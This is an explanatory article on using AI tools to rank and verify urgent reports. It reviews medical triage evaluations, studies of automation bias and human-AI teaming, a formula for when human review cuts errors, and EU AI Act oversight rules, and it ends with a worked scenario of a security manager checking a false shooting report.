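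OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public, in January 2026. The following month, Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test of it in *Nature Medicine*. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls the test the tool's first independent safety evaluation. Clinicians wrote 60 short cases from 21 areas of medicine. The researchers ran each case in 16 versions and compared the 960 answers with levels of urgency that three physicians had assigned independently.

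AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health ranked 52% of emergencies too low and 65% of non-urgent cases too high, but did well on cases in between. A tool that makes these errors moves cases towards the middle of the ranking, where the most urgent ones are harder to pick out. Any imperfect tool would show some of this pattern, because any error on the most urgent cases ranks them too low and any error on the least urgent ranks them too high.

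Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found that the 52% comes from only four of the test's 60 cases. Two describe a worsening of asthma and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The four cases, in 16 versions each, produced 64 answers, of which 33 were too low. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of those 33.

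Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the four cases, in their basic version, to six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies ranked too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
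| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

The medical facts were the same in every row. In the third row, every answer scored as too low was advice to see a doctor the same day. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted the free text into letters, and put this advice in the category for care within 24 to 48 hours. Many of the answers also included advice to go to the emergency department if a home test came back high or the symptoms returned.

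In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, the answer format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when answering in its own words. GPT-5.2 chose the right letter only 4 times out of 25, but also gave the right advice every time in its own words. A buyer who saw only one of these experiments could draw the wrong conclusion about which format is safer.

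The reference standard is also open to dispute. A physician who reviewed the answers did not agree that the asthma cases clearly needed the emergency department, though this was one reviewer's opinion against the original panel of three. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also didn't test ChatGPT Health itself. In the published answers for the basic version of the four cases, ChatGPT Health had ranked one too low. Their results are therefore good evidence that the 52% depends on how the researchers asked and scored the question, but weak evidence that the product is safe.

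Conditional answers also matter for security reports. "Call the guard, and if he heard shots, keep everyone away from the windows" is more useful to the manager than a score of 7 out of 10. A ranked list can give this kind of answer only if the software shows, beside each report, the next check and what to do depending on the result.

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, which compared two tools on 10,030 real hospital visits from the MIMIC-IV records database. Both tools were language models given triage instructions, and one also had a set of rules. Each tool assigned every patient a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, which the researchers compared with a reference level.

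| Result | Model with instructions | Model with instructions and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 57% | 43% |
| Too low | 13% | 30% |
| Too high | 29% | 27% |
| Level 1 patients ranked too low | 67% | 85% |
| Level 1 patients placed at level 3 or below | 2% | 45% |

The average doesn't show the most serious errors. The first tool ranked 13% of all patients too low, but it did so for two thirds of those at level 1. It placed nearly all of these at level 2, so they would still have been near the front of the queue. The tool with rules placed almost half of the level 1 patients at level 3 or below. Both tools did worse than average on sudden neurological symptoms, ranking 26% and 58% of those cases too low.

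When Heerschap and colleagues ran 40 cases 20 times each, the tool with rules gave each case the same level every time, while the other tool gave its most common answer in about 85% of runs. Consistency makes a tool easier to test and audit, but the tool with rules also repeated the same mistakes. A security team that compares ranking tools only on consistency could choose the worse one.

Tests of patient triage measure how well a model ranks urgency, not how well it verifies outbreaks. The model is given the patient's symptoms as fact and judges how soon the patient needs care. A health agency that hears of eleven unexplained deaths must also find out whether the deaths happened and whether they are connected. A model could correctly rank the report as urgent without any information about whether it is true.

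### Who pays for false reports

The person or company that sends a report often suffers little if it is false. If an app reports a shooting that didn't happen, the company may lose a few users, while the police have to answer the calls. The dispatch supervisor in Greenfield told the Athol Daily News that residents who phone to check what they read in CrimeRadar can tie up dispatchers who should be handling emergencies. In the formula, the sender's C_false is smaller than the responders', so the sender will pass on reports at a lower probability than the responders would choose.

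Responders may still have to act on an unconfirmed report. Police in Warren, Michigan, received a series of hoax calls about home invasions, gunmen and hostages. Cook reports in *'Reckless abuse': Mich. police commissioner decries uptick in swatting calls* that officers must treat each call as a legitimate threat until they find otherwise. The loss from ignoring a real gunman is so large that even a small chance of one justifies going to the house. But C_false is also large, because sending armed officers to an innocent family's home is dangerous.

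AI makes false reports easier to produce. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Dutch police went out dozens of times because young people had sent their parents fake footage of homeless intruders in the family home.

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, faced a similar burden from reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's submissions were "AI slop", meaning plausible accounts of flaws that did not exist. Only about 5% of all submissions had turned out to describe a real flaw. Each submission occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours. At those rates, the team would spend 30 to 240 person-hours reviewing submissions for every real flaw.

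The maintainers couldn't ignore the reports, because a flaw in such a widely used program could affect a huge number of devices. Instead, they stopped paying rewards for confirmed flaws at the end of January 2026, which removed one reason to send weak reports. AI was only part of the problem, since about 95% of submissions were not real vulnerabilities but only a fifth were obvious AI slop.

False alarms can also change how people respond to later warnings. In a rural part of Manitoba, Canada, firefighters receive automatic calls when an iPhone detects an apparent car crash. Often the phone has fallen onto the road after someone drove off with it on the roof of the car. Only 4 of the 12 alerts so far this year were real, according to HeadTopics' *iPhone crash detection feature causes false alarm surge*, and the department no longer sends its full team to these alerts.

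Sending a smaller crew first is a sensible response to alerts that are right a third of the time. At that rate, sending everyone makes sense only if it would prevent more than twice as much harm at a real crash as a needless trip would cause. A smaller crew ties up fewer people and can call for help. Ignoring the alerts would have been a mistake, because one of them was for a fiery crash between two trucks, and the crew was already on its way when the first person called emergency services.

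When the public loses trust in warnings, more people may die. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. A plausible explanation is that people ignored warnings because earlier ones had been false, but the study doesn't prove this because it compared areas, not individuals.

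The manager should therefore include the loss of trust in C_false. Suppose a false text telling staff to stay indoors causes a loss of 1 in missed work, and also makes 5% of them ignore the next real warning, which would have prevented a loss of 50. The second effect adds 2.5, so C_false becomes 3.5 and the threshold rises from about 2% to 6.5%. She may be able to reduce the loss of trust by wording the text carefully. Unlike "Attack at the market", "Unconfirmed report of shots near the market, stay inside while I check" is still accurate if the cause turns out to be a gas cylinder.

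## The case for human judgement in the decision

The manager's software could recommend whether to move her staff, or even send the order itself. Cvete Koneska of International SOS argues against relying on AI that much. In comments reported by Sims, she accepts that AI can find, combine and rank information quickly, but calls verification "a high-stakes task where careful human judgement remains indispensable". In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Can Verify Information, but Human Judgment Remains Essential*, she warns that misplaced dependence on AI can spread misinformation faster and delay critical decisions. For example, a false report of gunmen could occupy the manager for half an hour while a real problem goes unaddressed.

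The full argument for leaving the decision to a person has five premises:

1. The tools make errors with serious consequences.
2. Reviewers know things, or can find them out, that the tools cannot.
3. Reviewers use that knowledge instead of deferring to the tool.
4. Review costs less than the errors it prevents.
5. Someone must answer for the decision.

Someone would still need to answer for the decision even if the tool were right more often than any person. If staff walk into gunfire on the manager's orders, their families can ask her for an explanation, but they can't ask the software. The other premises depend on how well tools and people perform, so evidence could prove them wrong. Tools clearly make serious errors, such as counting copies of the same report as confirmation or reporting a charity event as a shooting, but it is much less clear that a reviewer catches them.

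### The case for automating routine checks

The strongest argument for automation is the volume of reports. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that teams protecting computer networks process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and that only a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins. At two minutes each, 20,000 alerts would take more than 80 eight-hour shifts. If a company requires a person to check every alert but employs only five analysts, most alerts will be checked hastily or not at all.

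Automation can free those analysts for the alerts that matter. *CORTEX* (2025) cites a system called AACT, which imitates analysts' decisions to close harmless alerts and escalate critical ones, and reportedly misses few threats. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a simulated cyber exercise in which an AI assistant cut false positives from 70% to 35% and investigation time from three hours to one. Analysts verified its decisions at first and gave it more freedom as they came to trust it, but they still had to reverse some of its actions, including mistaken blocks.

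Blocking a harmless connection does limited damage because an analyst can unblock it, but the manager can't undo an order that has already sent forty people into the street. She could safely let her software translate posts, group reports and close alerts about cities where the company has nobody. She could also let it send staff an automatic message to stay indoors while she checks a report, since a false alarm would do little harm. Automation is much harder to justify when an action is difficult to reverse, or when the evidence she needs isn't in any text the software can process.

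### What a reviewer can add

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64, a medium to large gain. Hedges' g is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. But people with AI did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two did better alone.

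When people were better at the task than the AI, combining the two outperformed either alone, by 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored only 55% and the combination 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying birds, people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

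Later trials of language models with doctors show a similar limit. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the doctor's and list the disagreements. The 70 US physicians in the trial scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the assisted doctors. Using the AI improved the doctors' scores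 considerably, but there is no sign that adding a doctor improved on the AI's score.

In these trials, though, the doctors had no patient to examine. They and the AI received the same written case, with the history, the examination and the test results. The manager, by contrast, can phone the guard and learn something that no article contains. That is the best reason for involving her, and the trials don't test it. They do suggest that a reviewer who only rereads the tool's summary would probably add little. A colleague at head office who reads the same briefing, knows nobody in the city and makes no calls is in the same position as those doctors.

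### Whether reviewers defer to the tool

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other information should make them doubt it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. The manager would make an error of commission if she moved her staff because of a false alert, and an error of omission if she ignored gunshots outside because her screen showed no alert. Most of the experiments measure only errors of commission.

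*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a very large effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
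|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the study measures trust in supposed AI advice, not the performance of a real product. But the run of correct suggestions at the start is realistic, because a security tool may be right for months before it reports an attack that isn't happening.

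Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from mid-2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. The errors lowered diagnostic performance by an average of 14 percentage points across all six cases, after adjustment (95% interval 8 to 20). If the three unaltered cases were unaffected, the loss on the altered ones was about 28 points.

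The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that suggests it can be, since incorrect recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The same review reports that people defer more to AI when its answers are harder to check, which is a concern for breaking news.

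Some studies find much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times. Of those switches, 38 were from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right, so switching did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure didn't change how often they made harmful switches, though it seemed to make those errors larger. These are simple counts and averages, without a statistical test.

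A cited source can make bad advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported that answer and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

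The researchers then looked at the 48 decisions in which the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may also have been harder. Still, the manager would face the same temptation, because her briefing's sentence about gunmen links to a post that does mention gunmen.

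All of this evidence comes from medicine because there is very little on security staff. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies have examined how trust signals affect analysts' decisions to escalate. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), people who work in cyber defence ranked over-reliance as a greater concern than hallucination, and most wanted to keep a human in the loop. That study proposes an experiment with senior and junior analysts under time pressure. Until someone runs it, we can only guess how large the effect is in a security team.

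### What a review is worth

A reviewer can also introduce errors by rejecting correct outputs. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 judgements and gets 100 wrong. The manager corrects 60% of the errors, which leaves 40. She also overturns 5% of the 900 correct judgements, which adds 45. The total is 85, so all her work has reduced the error rate from 10% only to 8.5%. In general:

error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × o

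Here e is the tool's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and o is the share of its correct outputs that she overturns. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Change from the example | Error rate before review | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 8.5% |
| She corrects 80% of errors | 10% | 6.5% |
| She overturns 1% of correct outputs | 10% | 4.9% |
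| She overturns 10% of correct outputs | 10% | 13% |
| The tool is wrong 30% of the time | 30% | 15.5% |
| The tool is wrong 5% of the time | 5% | 6.75% |

Making fewer needless changes helps more than catching more errors, because the tool's correct outputs far outnumber its wrong ones. If e is the tool's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and o is the share of correct outputs she wrongly changes, review reduces errors only if e × c > (1 − e) × o, or equivalently e > o ÷ (c + o). This reviewer corrects 60% of errors and wrongly changes 5% of correct outputs, so her break-even point is a tool error rate of 0.05 ÷ 0.65, or about 7.7%. If the company buys a better tool with a 5% error rate and changes nothing else, her review will add more errors than it removes.

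Chanda and colleagues published counts that allow this calculation for real people. The model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, an error rate of 12.5%. When the model was wrong, the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of 92 cases, so c was 34%. When it was right, they ended with a wrong answer in 67 of 644 cases, so o was 10%. The physicians' final error rate was 17.4%, far below their 29% without the model but above the model's.

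The study tested human review under unfavourable conditions. The physicians answered exam-style questions and were told not to look anything up, while the model had already searched guidelines and textbooks. The study also left out questions where the model's search had found too little evidence. A security manager who can phone someone to check a claim should do better, especially when the tool's sources are three copies of the same post.

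The formula counts all errors equally, but they rarely cause equal harm. Suppose the manager's 60 corrections are real threats that the tool had dismissed, each with a loss of 50, and her 45 new errors are needless precautions, each with a loss of 1. Her review prevents a loss of 3,000 and causes one of 45. If instead she corrects 60 false alarms and dismisses 45 real threats, she saves 60 and loses 2,250. The error rate falls to 8.5% in both cases, so a company that tracks only this rate would not notice the difference.

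At five minutes per judgement, a reviewer needs about 83 hours to complete 1,000 reviews and remove 15 errors, or more than five hours per error. This is clearly worthwhile if the error would have sent people towards gunfire, but not if it would have put the wrong street name in a monthly log.

She can save most of that time if the tool can flag its doubtful outputs. Suppose it sends her only 200 of the 1,000, and these contain 70 of the 100 errors. She corrects 42 of them and wrongly overturns 6 or 7 of the other 130. The error rate falls to about 6.5%, lower than when she reviewed everything, with a fifth of the work.

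*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes conformal prediction, a statistical way to decide when a person should choose. The system lists enough possible answers to include the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the list has only one answer, the system acts on it; otherwise, a person chooses. On some tasks, people who had to choose from such a list made more accurate decisions.

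The probability is reliable only if new cases resemble the past cases the developers used to set up the system, and cases in the first hour of an attack may not. Language models' statements of confidence are even less reliable, since the chatbots in the psychiatric test reported high confidence every time they ranked an emergency too low. The manager should therefore review any output that would trigger a serious or irreversible action, whatever confidence the tool reports.

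### Answering for the decision

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, has made the best-known criticism of human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that policies requiring review rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Sterz and colleagues report that he analysed 41 policy documents from around the world. They also report that critics, including Green, worry that oversight can merely make imperfect systems look legitimate. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

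Suppose the manager must approve every alert and receives forty an hour. She has ninety seconds for each, too little time for a phone call. Her approval would prevent few errors, but after a disaster the company could point to her name in the log. Green wants evidence that people can oversee a system before a policy relies on them to do so. This is reasonable given the experiments on automation bias, most of which appeared after his article.

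Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed, but cite cases in which operators did catch a system's errors. Their reply is to specify what a person needs for oversight to work:

- **Power to change the outcome.** The manager can stop an order before it reaches her staff.
- **Knowledge of the situation.** She can open the sources, knows the area and understands what the tool gets wrong.
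- **Self-control.** She is alert enough to follow through on her decision, which is unlikely after twelve hours at a screen where nothing happens.
- **Suitable intentions.** She wants to protect her staff, not just clear the queue before her shift ends.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. It would be unfair to hold someone to account who lacks these. If a junior employee clicks "approve" on a briefing he can't check, under a policy that penalises delay, it would be fairer to hold the executive who designed the policy to account for the decision.

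Accountability doesn't require a person to approve each output. A manager can decide in advance that the software may tell staff to stay indoors whenever a report of shooting appears within a kilometre of the office. She answers for that rule, checks how often it goes wrong and can switch it off. Critics and defenders of oversight could probably agree on this arrangement. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* argues that the European version of oversight rests on doubtful assumptions about human judgement, what overseers can know and what institutions are responsible for, but it still regards oversight as a necessary safeguard.

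### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26(2), the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

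*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that a system can count as high-risk in two ways. It can be a product covered by EU product safety law, or a safety component of one, or it can serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Annex III also lists systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending out emergency services. A company's tool for following news about its own offices does not obviously fit any of these categories, so a buyer in the EU should get legal advice on her use.

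The duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety law. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch in the Act, which requires the provider to make overseers aware of automation bias even though the bias also depends on individual, motivational and organisational factors that the provider doesn't control. A software company can display a warning, but it can't give the manager more time or stop her employer from penalising delay. Awareness may not be enough either, as the doctors with 20 hours of training showed.

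The duty is also hard to enforce. Proving that automation bias distorted a decision would require knowing what the overseer would have decided without it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly argues that an auditor can set standards for documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy, but can't easily establish with traditional methods whether human oversight is effective.

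An employer has a duty of care towards its staff whether or not the AI Act covers its software, though the details vary by country. In the EU, a 1989 directive on safety and health at work makes employers responsible for workers' safety in every aspect related to their work. Hiring outside experts doesn't relieve them of that responsibility, and an employer would have a hard time arguing that buying a verification tool does.

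### Giving the reviewer something to add

The most useful change is for the reviewer to phone a witness or the local police instead of rereading the summary. None of the trials above compared the two, so this advice rests on reasoning. It does fit the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that people improve on an AI when they are better at the task than it is.

The evidence for writing down a view before seeing the tool's answer is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, however, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 3 points higher than those who answered first, but this could be due to chance (95% interval from 1.7 lower to 7.6 higher). They scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was statistically significant. The AI was usually right in that trial, so being influenced by it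 did little harm. People may also abandon an answer after writing it down. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians answered first, but they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the model contradicted.

A note made in advance is still worth the ten seconds it takes, because it shows the manager how much the tool has changed her view, but she should not show it to the tool. Everett and colleagues compared a sample of 58 cases. When the AI was given the doctor's answer, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it wasn't. In some cases the doctor's view influenced the AI even though it had been told to disregard it. If a manager types "I think this is an attack, please check", the tool may just repeat her guess.

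Showing sources helps only if they are easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, except when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the task alone. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments and found that, on average, neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly affected results. The manager therefore gains more from seeing the original sentence, who wrote it and when it was posted than from a paragraph explaining the tool's assessment of it. The screen should also show which reports are based on others. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing displays that indicate whether a source proves an answer or is merely about the same subject.

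One way of showing disagreement improved doctors' scores in a randomised test. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, which averaged ratings from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

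The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which of them worked. The researchers also inserted the errors, and other models may spot inserted errors more easily than errors they would make themselves. In the market story, three models that had all read the same post could produce a green light. A traffic light based on how many separate people saw the event would be more useful, but none of these trials tested one.

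The reviewer also needs the authority and the time to stop an action. A company can have the software hold any order that moves people until someone approves it, and name a deputy in case the manager can't be reached. It must also decide what happens if nobody answers. For reports of shooting, an order to stay inside is usually the better default, because the manager can lift it later. None of the trials tested this kind of hold, but errors in the pathology study were larger under time pressure, which is a reason to give the reviewer time to make a phone call.

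Escalation rules should name events that anyone can recognise, such as "Call the regional director if someone on site hears gunfire, or before any order that puts staff on the street". A rule like "Escalate serious incidents" leaves the manager to work out what counts as serious. Sims quotes James Wood, security director for Northern Europe at International SOS, who says the biggest barriers arise at the point of decision rather than in awareness of risk. Written triggers take little effort to write, but the trials provide no evidence on how much they help.

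A team can test its own review by running a drill on old reports whose outcomes are known. It could attach correct tool outputs to most of the reports and wrong ones to the rest, then count how many wrong outputs the reviewers catch (c in the formula) and how many correct ones they reject (o). The drill needs correct outputs because without them a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

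### The market report again

At 2:11, the software finds the post about gunmen at the central market. Under the manager's standing rule, it immediately messages the staff: "Unconfirmed report of shots near the market. Stay inside while we check." The manager reads the post but not the software's assessment, and writes "attack, maybe one in three" in her log.

She phones the guard at the office door and asks what he has seen and heard, without mentioning gunmen. He heard one loud bang. He can see smoke above a restaurant, and people are walking towards it with their phones out. She changes her note to "one in ten, probably an explosion".

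By half past two, the software has the local news story and the item from the headline site. It rates an attack as likely and drafts an order to move the staff to a hotel. The draft cites three sources and looks convincing. But the screen shows that the news story quotes the post, the headline site reworded the news story, and the guard's account contradicts all three. The software can't send the order without her approval. Because the order would put people on the street, the written trigger requires her to call the regional director before approving it. They agree within five minutes to keep everyone where they are.

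If the guard had heard repeated shots and seen people running from the market, she would have had him lock the doors and then called the police and the director, without waiting for an article. If the guard hadn't answered her call, she would have tried the next number on her list, with the staff already indoors.

At five past three, the police announce that a gas cylinder exploded, and the manager lifts the order to stay inside. In the log, she marks the software's assessment as wrong and her own as right. The company now has one more case for working out how many of the software's errors she catches.
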